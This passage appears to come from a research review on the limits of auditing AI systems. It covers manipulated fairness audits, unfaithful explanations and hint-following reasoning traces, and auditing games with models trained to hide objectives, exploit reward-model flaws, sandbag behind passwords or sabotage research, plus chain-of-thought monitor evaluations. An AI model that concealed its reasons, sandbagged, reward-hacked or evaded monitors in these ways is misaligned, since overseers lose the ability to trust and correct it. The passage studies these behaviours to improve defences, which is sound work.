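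To learn about that system, the auditor needs a second source that the platform does not control, or at least does not adjust for the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest using the ordinary user interface. The auditor collects some decisions there, compares them with answers from the official interface and counts the mismatches.

If the two sources describe cases identically, a single mismatch shows that something is wrong, but usually their descriptions differ. For example, a recruitment platform's audit interface may have a field for gender while its public page accepts only a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names. Some guesses will be wrong, so even an honest platform will produce mismatches. The auditor therefore estimates how many mismatches an honest platform would produce and reports a problem only if there are clearly more.

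Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this in a simulation with census records. Their unfair model predicted high incomes for women at 0.24 times the rate for men, below the 0.8 they required. The simulated platform hid this by changing 32% of the unfavourable answers about women. The auditor guessed gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. It used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks and detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

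That figure is less certain than it looks. With 127 cross-checks, wrong guesses alone should produce about seven mismatches, and about a dozen would be enough to flag manipulation. Under the formula from Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, a manipulation rate of 32% should produce about 43 mismatches, making detection almost certain. The formula applies that rate to every cross-check, but the simulated platform changed only unfavourable answers about women, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, adding a second source, even an imperfect one, can reveal a substitution that can't be detected from a single source.

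The second source loses its value if the platform can influence how the auditor calibrates it. If the platform persuades the auditor that first names predict gender much less accurately than they do, it can pass off its own manipulation as guessing errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the test then detects manipulation no more often than it raises false alarms, however many cross-checks the auditor makes. They recommend calibrating with a census or another external survey, never with figures from the platform.

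An auditor could also use a set of past cases with known correct answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) show that such a set gives no protection if the platform knows it, because the platform can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. A private set helps, since changing answers to close a gap between groups tends to make some of them wrong. But even unmanipulated models make mistakes, so a platform can hide its changes among the errors the auditor expects. If the correct answers show no gap between the groups, the method cannot detect the manipulation, because answers that look fair are also what the auditor expects to see.

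The experiments used private sets of up to 5,000 cases, drawn from employment records and photographs of celebrities. When the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling, the amount of unfairness a platform could hide shrank to zero as the set grew. Smiles are easy to recognise, so an honest model makes few errors, which leaves little room to hide changes among them. In the other settings shown, a platform could still hide some unfairness even with the largest sets. Benefit claims are probably more like these harder tasks, since investigators disagree about them.

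Auditors can pool their results, for instance when hospitals or employers each hold too few cases to judge a model alone. They only need to exchange counts of favourable decisions, not confidential records, but each has to trust the others' counts. In an example from *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* by Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), a language model flagged comments about two religious groups as toxic at rates 23 percentage points apart. Twenty honest auditors could measure this gap together, but when two dishonest auditors joined them and reported invented counts, the model appeared fair.

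Biswas and colleagues propose having auditors report in rounds and giving less weight to any auditor whose reports do not fit their own earlier ones. In their experiments, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the threshold were harder to judge correctly. The scheme assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate and that the provider cannot tell audit queries from ordinary traffic. If the provider can tell them apart, the honest auditors' counts are no more reliable than answers from a single official interface.

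### Hiding the questions

Even when a provider can recognise an audit, the auditor can conceal which answers it will use. Godinot and colleagues propose that the two sides first agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000. The provider answers all of them and commits to its answers with a cryptographic digest, which would reveal any later changes. The auditor then picks 400 at random and retrieves only those answers.

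The retrieval uses a technique called private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a database entry without the owner learning which one. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit with 400 questions, which matters to a provider with trade secrets. A retrieval from a one-gibibyte database took only about a tenth of a second.

A provider that wants to cheat can no longer change just the answers that count. It has to make the whole candidate set look fair, with some margin, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the full set. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for data on credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech. The figures below assume that the auditor has 50 check questions:

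| Data and groups compared | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Chance of detection | Changed answers, hidden questions | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 20% | 152 of 13,500 | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 68% | 156 of 2,778 | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 1.5% | 26 of 36,450 | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions appears to nearly double the chance of detection in two of these cases, but the provider also changes more answers when they are hidden. In the ordinary audit, it removes half of its gap, which is just enough to pass. In the audit with hidden questions, it removes the entire gap to be as safe as possible. If it removed only half there too, it would change about the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit, and the check questions would catch it about as often, but it would fail the fairness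 test roughly half the time, depending on which cases the auditor drew. Hiding the questions therefore forces the provider to choose between a serious risk of failing and a larger deception that is easier to detect. The formula behind the method gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass with a chosen probability, but it does not prove that fewer would fail.

The method helps little when the gap is small and one group is rare, as the hate speech figures show. The smaller language group made up only 8% of the cases, so the provider needed to change very few answers. Godinot and colleagues recommend drawing equal numbers from each group where possible. The candidate set must also resemble the cases the system handles in real use. Otherwise, a provider could treat everyone in the set fairly and everyone else as before.

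### Flexible models are harder to pin down

A provider can answer every audit question truthfully and then replace its model. The auditor could return and repeat its questions, so a careful provider would choose a new model that gives the same answers to those questions but different answers to others. How much those other answers can differ depends on the kind of model.

Suppose the benefits agency flagged every claim with an income below some cut-off, and that there were 1,000 possible cut-offs. An auditor could start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each question. Ten questions would locate the cut-off, which determines the decision on every other claim. A flexible model might instead flag an income of €900, approve €901 and flag €902 again. The auditor then learns only about the incomes tested, and the order of the questions makes no difference.

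*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling with the right number from each group. The paper also calculates how far the demographic parity gap could move after the audit while all the tested answers stayed the same. The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a range of 2. If the auditor tests a share *a* of all possible cases in one group and a share *b* in the other, the range left open is 2 − (*a* + *b*). Testing 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8.

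Real models cannot fit every pattern, so the paper also measured the range for four common types of model, in 500 configurations, with audits that covered 10% of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left little room for a later change. The range generally grew with a model's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary answers. For the most flexible models, the range came close to the maximum of 2 on data about incomes and student grades. The effect was much weaker on data about reoffending, where none of the models could fit arbitrary answers well.

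These ranges describe the worst case. A model at either extreme would decide untested claims almost entirely by group, and few agencies would find that useful. A provider that also cares about accuracy has less freedom than the theorem allows. Still, an auditor cannot count on well-chosen questions to make up for a small sample, and the models that institutions now buy are often flexible. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access.

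A cryptographic proof that the model in use is the one the auditor examined can provide additional evidence. It prevents the provider from replacing the model later, but *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model certified on data its provider had already seen could score over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh data. Such a certificate means little unless the test data are independent of the model.

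### What the theorems assume

The results on manipulation concern systems that make yes-or-no decisions about two groups, usually judged by a single measure of fairness. Most of them can be extended to other measures, but an audit of a chatbot's free-form advice would need a different analysis. The results also assume that the provider knows the auditor's criterion and can freely change individual answers. The mathematics counts the changed answers but leaves out the difficulty and risk of changing them. In a real company, someone would have to build a system to change the answers and keep it secret from colleagues, and an employee might report it. Penalties could make deception unattractive even if the chance of detection were only 10%.

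Other assumptions favour the auditor. The check questions work only if their answers come from the system in use. The second source works only if the platform does not recognise the auditor there too. The 3/*n* rule requires random, independent tests, so three thousand slight variations on one prompt are much weaker evidence than three thousand separate cases.

The theorems show that a provider could fake a pass, but not how often companies deceive their auditors or whether any particular pass was fake. For claim A, they establish that a black-box audit can miss some important faults even when the auditor makes no mistake. How many it misses in practice depends on which faults systems have and what access auditors get.

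## Tests of whether explanations name what drove an output

People who cannot learn enough from a system's answers can ask for the reasons behind them, but only the real reasons are useful. If the benefits agency gives a claimant the wrong reason for a high score, the claimant will correct the wrong document, and an auditor who believes it will look for faults in the wrong place. Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation against facts about the model that they had either proved or built into it.

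### The legal right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people like her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to heise online's news report *ECJ*, the data the agency disclosed showed very good creditworthiness, which left the refusal unexplained.

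An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the authorities then disagreed about what it still had to tell her. A second court consulted an expert, who proposed that she receive the personal data used, the formula, her value on each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

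The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far the result would have changed with different data. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side.

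The company has to describe what it actually applied, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation would not meet this standard. But the customer usually has to rely on the company's own claim that the explanation is faithful.

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, when a decision based on their output significantly affects someone. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies even when a human takes part in the decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made without human involvement.

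Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU amended the Act and postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the general starting date did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, so the right appears to be in force. It is less clear which systems the right covers, because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A company might argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply.

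### Scores for individual features

Feature attribution, a common way to explain an output, assigns each input feature a number for its contribution. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from an average case, adds the details of the actual case in every possible order, and averages the effect of each detail. Suppose the average benefit claim scores 33 and a particular claim scores 83. Adding only the mismatch between declared income and payroll records raises the score to 53, while adding only the type of rental contract raises it to 43. The mismatch therefore adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. The rental contract adds 10 or 30 points, so its value is 20. Together they account for the 50 points between this claim and the average one.

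Integrated Gradients, another popular method, moves from a baseline to the actual case in tiny steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way.

It is tempting to read a positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. Two models with a single feature show why this can be wrong:

| Value of the feature | Output of model A | Output of model B |
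|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 (actual case) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.33 |

As the feature increases from its baseline, model A's output rises to 2 and then falls back to 1, while model B's rises steadily to 1. Both outputs end 1 higher than at the baseline. Because there is only one feature, it gets the whole difference as its score, which is +1 in both models. Yet a further increase in the feature lowers model A's output and raises model B's.

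Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem affects every method with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have. The first is completeness. For a model *f*, a case *x* and baseline cases *X*, the feature scores φ<sub>*j*</sub> must add up to the difference between the actual output and the average baseline output:

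Σ φ<sub>*j*</sub> = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]

The second is linearity, which means that features that do not interact get the same scores as they would in separate models.

Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide whether the output rises or falls as that feature increases. Let *r* be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models whose output rises, and *s* the lowest among models whose output falls. The theorem states that *r* + *s* ≤ 1. Ignoring the score and tossing a coin would give *r* = *s* = 1/2, which also adds up to 1.

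The proof builds two models, one whose output rises near the case in question and one whose output falls. Their outputs far from the case are then adjusted until both models have the same score, so nobody can tell them apart from the score alone. The theorem requires models flexible enough to allow such adjustments, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and a baseline that includes cases some distance away.

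A worst-case theorem doesn't show how well the methods work on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the methods to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on both questions. Some methods that use only small changes around the case did better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

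These mistakes can have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated SHAP-type scores near zero as evidence that certain entry criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit, but in general a score near zero does not show that a criterion has no effect.

SHAP correctly divides the difference between one output and the average output among the model's inputs, but a claimant usually wants to know what would happen if some detail were different. For linear models, the scores can show that too. For more complex models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. The benefits agency could do this with black-box access.

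Institutions also use attribution to rank the features that matter most to a model overall. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful to the model.
- It is stable when someone retrains the model on the same data with a different random seed.
- It is complete, which here means that it ranks every feature without ties.

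Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so one credit model may rely more on income and an equally good one more on the ratio. If the ranking of features by importance is the same for both models, it is wrong about one of them. Calling the two features tied is the only way to avoid this error, but it leaves the ranking incomplete. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

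They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models, which brought reversals in the ranking below 1%. The average is a more stable measure of what the data support, but a claimant wants to know about the one model that scored their claim, and the average may be wrong about that model. An auditor can still rank the features of the model in use, but the ranking may change when the model is retrained.

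### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested when it mentioned the effect of different personal data. Such an explanation can make an audit much faster.

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how an auditor can find out whether a model uses a particular feature. They begin with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. Suppose such a model gives the income mismatch a weight of 2, rent arrears a weight of 1 and nationality a weight of 0. A counterfactual explanation, which gives the shortest way across the cut-off, would change the mismatch twice as much as the arrears and would not change nationality. These changes are always proportional to the weights,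 so the auditor needs only one explanation to learn whether the model uses nationality.

Without explanations, an auditor would have to compare about 300 random pairs of claims for a 95% chance of catching an effect of nationality that appears in 1% of pairs.

Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions about the input. The explanation for each decision was the path of questions that led to it. In a tree trained on income data, the auditor needed 11 queries on average to find out that the model used gender, compared with 248 for random testing. In the largest tree trained on credit card defaults, the figures were 54 and 905.

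The auditor in these examples knows the type of model, and the types are simple. With a more complex model, a counterfactual explanation may show one way to change the decision and leave out others, so a company could choose the least embarrassing one. The company might tell a claimant that a higher declared income would have lowered their score, which may be true even if a different nationality would have lowered it too.

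Yadav and colleagues also assume that the company is honest. If a substitute model supplies both the decisions and the explanations, the auditor cannot detect the substitution. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can submit the changed claim and see whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts. Confirming that no smaller change would have altered the decision is harder, and for some models it takes an impractical amount of computation.

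### Hints planted in exam questions

A language model's own explanation, in its answer or reasoning trace, is easy to read but may be unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility to a reader and usefulness as separate qualities that need separate tests.

To test faithfulness, researchers can give a model a reason they have chosen themselves and see whether it mentions that reason. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the most widely used version of this experiment in 2025:

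1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. If it switches to that option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether its reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

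Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They answered 498 questions from two established tests, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Five of them consisted of added text, and models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 of those runs. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, decided whether each trace acknowledged the hint:

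| What the hint said | Switches to the suggested answer | Share of traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

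The overall rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, almost twice the 39% in the earlier experiment. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. The provider may also have updated the model, and the two judges may have applied different standards. Each rate therefore describes DeepSeek-R1 under particular test conditions, not a fixed property of the model.

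Some switches may also have happened by chance. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the same wrong answer to the top of the list, yet models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If rewording a prompt causes about as many chance switches, they could make up more than a quarter of the 650 in the first row of the table. A model that switched by chance was not influenced by the hint and has nothing to acknowledge, so the true acknowledgment rate for that row could be noticeably higher than 35.5%. Chance would matter much less for the hints that caused thousands of switches.

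Even so, the experiment is fairly direct evidence for claim A, because the researchers know about the influence independently of the explanation. Something similar could easily happen at the benefits agency. A language model might read a claimant's file, follow an earlier official's note that the claim looks suspicious, and then cite only the payroll records to justify its advice. The claimant would dispute the payroll records and never learn about the note. The experiment does not show how often this happens with real files, where hints may be less obvious and the model is not answering exam questions.

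Most people see only the final answer, not the reasoning trace. Young also searched both for keywords related to the hints. On average, about 87.5% of traces contained such words, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces and none of the final answers contained them.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looks at the same runs case by case, with slightly different rules for including them. In 10,506 cases where models followed a hint, the keywords appeared as follows:

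| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Young interprets the difference as suppression, meaning that the models recognise the hint's influence but leave it out of their answers, but the counts alone can't establish that. Final answers are usually much shorter than traces, so they would leave out a lot even without suppression. The keywords are also broad. Those for the hint about an earlier conversation include "consistent", which could appear in reasoning about almost any subject. Whatever the cause, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that the hint played a part.

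### How much depends on the judge

A trace can mention the professor's opinion without presenting it as a reason for the answer. It might include the opinion and a plan to work through the question independently, then reach the professor's answer by a different argument. Whether that counts as an acknowledgement depends on the standard used.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for set phrases gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to decide the unclear cases raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the answer depended on the hint, gave a rate of 69.7%. The last two rates differ by 12.9 percentage points for the same model outputs.

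The difference was larger for some models and hints. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%, and the two methods agreed on individual cases little more often than chance. An institution that picked the top model in a published faithfulness ranking might therefore be choosing according to the judge's standard.

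Young compared the classifiers with each other but not with human judgements, so there is no independent way to tell which is most accurate. All three classified a substantial share of traces as failing to acknowledge the hint, and the lowest estimate was 17%.

### Missing reasons and false reasons

A trace that omits the hint may still give true reasons for the answer. A model might use knowledge of chemistry to rule out two of four options and then follow the professor's opinion on the other two. If the trace contains only the chemistry, it is incomplete, but everything in it may be true and may have influenced the answer. The hint experiment checks only whether the trace mentions the hint, so it cannot distinguish this case from one where the model made up the chemistry afterwards.

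This objection means that the low rates do not measure the share of traces that are fabricated, and an incomplete trace may still give a monitor useful warning. But for someone trying to contest a decision, a missing reason can be as harmful as a false one. The claimant with a suspicious note in their file needs to know about the note, even if the remarks about payroll records are accurate.

To find out whether the stated reasons matter, researchers can remove them. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from models' reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks. The table gives the share of deletions that changed the answer for four of the models on two of the tasks:

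| Model | Judging whether a film review is positive | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty describe reasoning as decorative when single steps rarely matter and the reasoning as a whole does not improve accuracy. But a step can be unnecessary without being false. If a review calls a film dull, slow and badly acted, any one of these remarks shows that it is negative, so deleting one of the others does not change the answer. In most of the low-scoring cases, a single sentence was enough to recover the answer. When Basu and Chakraborty wrote reviews with conflicting signals, deletions changed the answer about 30% of the time in three models that otherwise scored low. A capable model may also work out a missing step for itself.

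The two questions had very different answers for Kimi-K2.5. It solved 2% of the mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first, yet deleting a single step of its reasoning changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The reasoning clearly helped, but no particular sentence in it can be identified as the reason for the answer.

Asking for better explanations did not solve the problem. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but the share of steps that mattered rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

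A more promising approach is to treat an explanation as a prediction. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose judging a model's description of itself by whether it matches the model's behaviour on related inputs. If a model's explanation to the agency is that nationality played no part in its recommendation, the agency can change the nationality in the file and run the model again. If the recommendation changes, the explanation was false. If it stays the same, the explanation has passed one test, though nationality might still matter in combination with another detail.

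GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the newest models in these experiments, and both already have successors. Faithfulness rates differ so much between models, even within the same family, that these results are a poor basis for predicting the successors' rates.

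## Tests of auditors and monitors on known faults

Changing the nationality in a file and running the model again only helps if the auditor already suspects that nationality matters, and auditors usually start without a suspicion. If they find nothing, nobody can tell whether the system is sound or the audit was poor. Researchers therefore test audits on faults they have planted themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a second group looks for the fault without knowing what the first did. The first group can then count what the second finds and misses. If some of the models have no planted fault, it can also count false alarms.

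### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game of this kind in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models have flaws, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model in the game had learned from documents describing 52 such flaws. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to answers that end with a film recommendation. Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

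*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated a model found its hidden objective. This shows that auditors can find such a fault, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would. The same people can't repeat the test because they now know the answer.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent that played the same game found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The most important tools were a search engine for the training data and a set of interpretability tools, which show what a model computes on the way to an answer. Both required inside access. Anthropic had developed its agents on this game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar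 model.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a copy of the model from Llama 3.3, which anyone can download. Marks and colleagues had extracted information about the flaws from the original model in 1.2% of attempts with one black-box method and 11.4% with another. Both rates were close to zero on the copy. However, Sheshadri's group found a signal inside the copy that was active when the model exploited a flaw, whether by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. They knew what they were looking for and are unsure whether the signal would have led an auditor to the objective.

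### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* is a much larger test, with 14 planted behaviours such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models, and trained them all not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

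| What the agent could use | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from another auditing program, Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied beginnings for the target's own answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
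| Chat, plus a tool that alters internal values to make the target more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models that had received the stronger training against confessing. Even on the easiest models, the best black-box tools did better. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, in eight with an interpretability tool, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

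The agent in *AuditBench* could not search the training data, which had been one of the two most useful aids in Anthropic's earlier test. This may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. The agent also often failed to use the evidence it had. When the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests, an interpretability tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools.

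The average success rate also ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and nobody knows which of their methods produces faults most like those in real systems. The scoring was lenient too. If an auditor gave the benefits agency ten possible faults, the agency would still have to find out which, if any, was real.

### Telling faulty models from healthy ones

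The agent in *AuditBench* could rely on every model having a hidden fault. Real auditors can't, so they must also be able to recognise a model without one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this ability at the UK AI Security Institute with partners. Sandbagging means that a model conceals its abilities, for example by doing badly on a safety test. One team prepared five models, some of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others performed normally but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

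After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly, having flagged all three healthy models and missed one of the two sandbagging models. Tools that read the models' internal values worked better than black-box methods, but also raised false alarms. The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

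Extra training on a single correct example from the relevant test brought every sandbagging model up to its full performance, but it also improved some models that were not sandbagging. An improvement therefore did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, and an institution could remove this kind of fault without learning whether it was there. Taylor and colleagues studied only one team of auditors and ten models, including those from a trial game, so they give no general detection rates.

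*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used more auditors and had them examine research projects instead of models. An expert researcher carried out ten projects honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach a wrong main conclusion. The 25 auditors carried out 104 audits, spending up to 90 minutes on each. They had the code, the results and a log of the researcher's commands, and could use AI assistants and run their own experiments.

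The auditors estimated the probability that each project had been sabotaged. In randomly chosen pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project had the higher estimate 59% of the time (uncertainty interval 37% to 77%). Guessing would give 50%. Auditors fully identified only 17% of the deliberate flaws they encountered, and 16 of the study's 33 flaws went entirely undetected.

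The best AI auditors probably did better, although they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, and its equivalent of the 59% figure was 73%. Auditors also tended to find different flaws. With half marks for partial answers, a single human auditor scored 21.9% on average, while pooling every human audit of a project raised the score to 47.0%, assuming someone could tell the correct diagnoses from the wrong ones.

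These auditors had nearly full access to the project, so secrecy does not explain their failures. But they had little time and faced an opponent who already knew the honest results. Most faults in a benefits agency's model would come from carelessness, and nobody would be trying to hide them. The study is therefore stronger evidence about deliberate deception than about ordinary mistakes.

### Monitors that read reasoning traces

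Many monitors are themselves language models that read a record of another model's work and answer a question about it, such as whether the model cheated. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure how well this works. There are three types:

- **Intervention tests** change one thing in a task and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. One of them adds a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case.
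- **Process tests** use problems for which experts have listed the known solutions. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.
- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks where the result shows what the model did. If a program passes tests that no honest program could pass, the model must have cheated.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the suite, score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

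score = (share of true cases it flags) × (share of other cases it leaves alone)

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and leaves alone 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Process tests have no clear negative cases, so Guan and colleagues set the second rate to 1 for these tests.

Intervention tests, like the hint experiments, must correct for answers the model would have given without the intervention. Suppose a model picks an option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time when a hint points to it. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the answers that match it. A monitor gets full marks for the first rate if it attributes at least that share to the hint.

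In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning trace than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Even monitors that saw only the trace did much better than those that saw only actions. Longer traces generally made monitoring easier. However, monitors scored very low on a test of whether a model was siding with the user in a personal dispute. They also missed cases where a model falsely reported that it had finished a task, perhaps because such a lie needs little reasoning.

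A trace does not have to be fully faithful to be useful in this way. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. A monitor that knows the answer can still follow the incomplete trace. They add that full faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure, whereas researchers can count how often a monitor is right. This is a good argument for using incomplete traces to monitor for a specified kind of misbehaviour, but it does not extend to claimants, who need the missing reason.

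OpenAI has since reported results for new models in their system cards, the safety reports it publishes with a release. In 2025 it had followed two large training runs and found no material decline in how well monitors could read the traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, did report a decline. Compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model scored as follows on average:

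| What the monitor saw | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Lower at most trace lengths |
| Actions and final outputs | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

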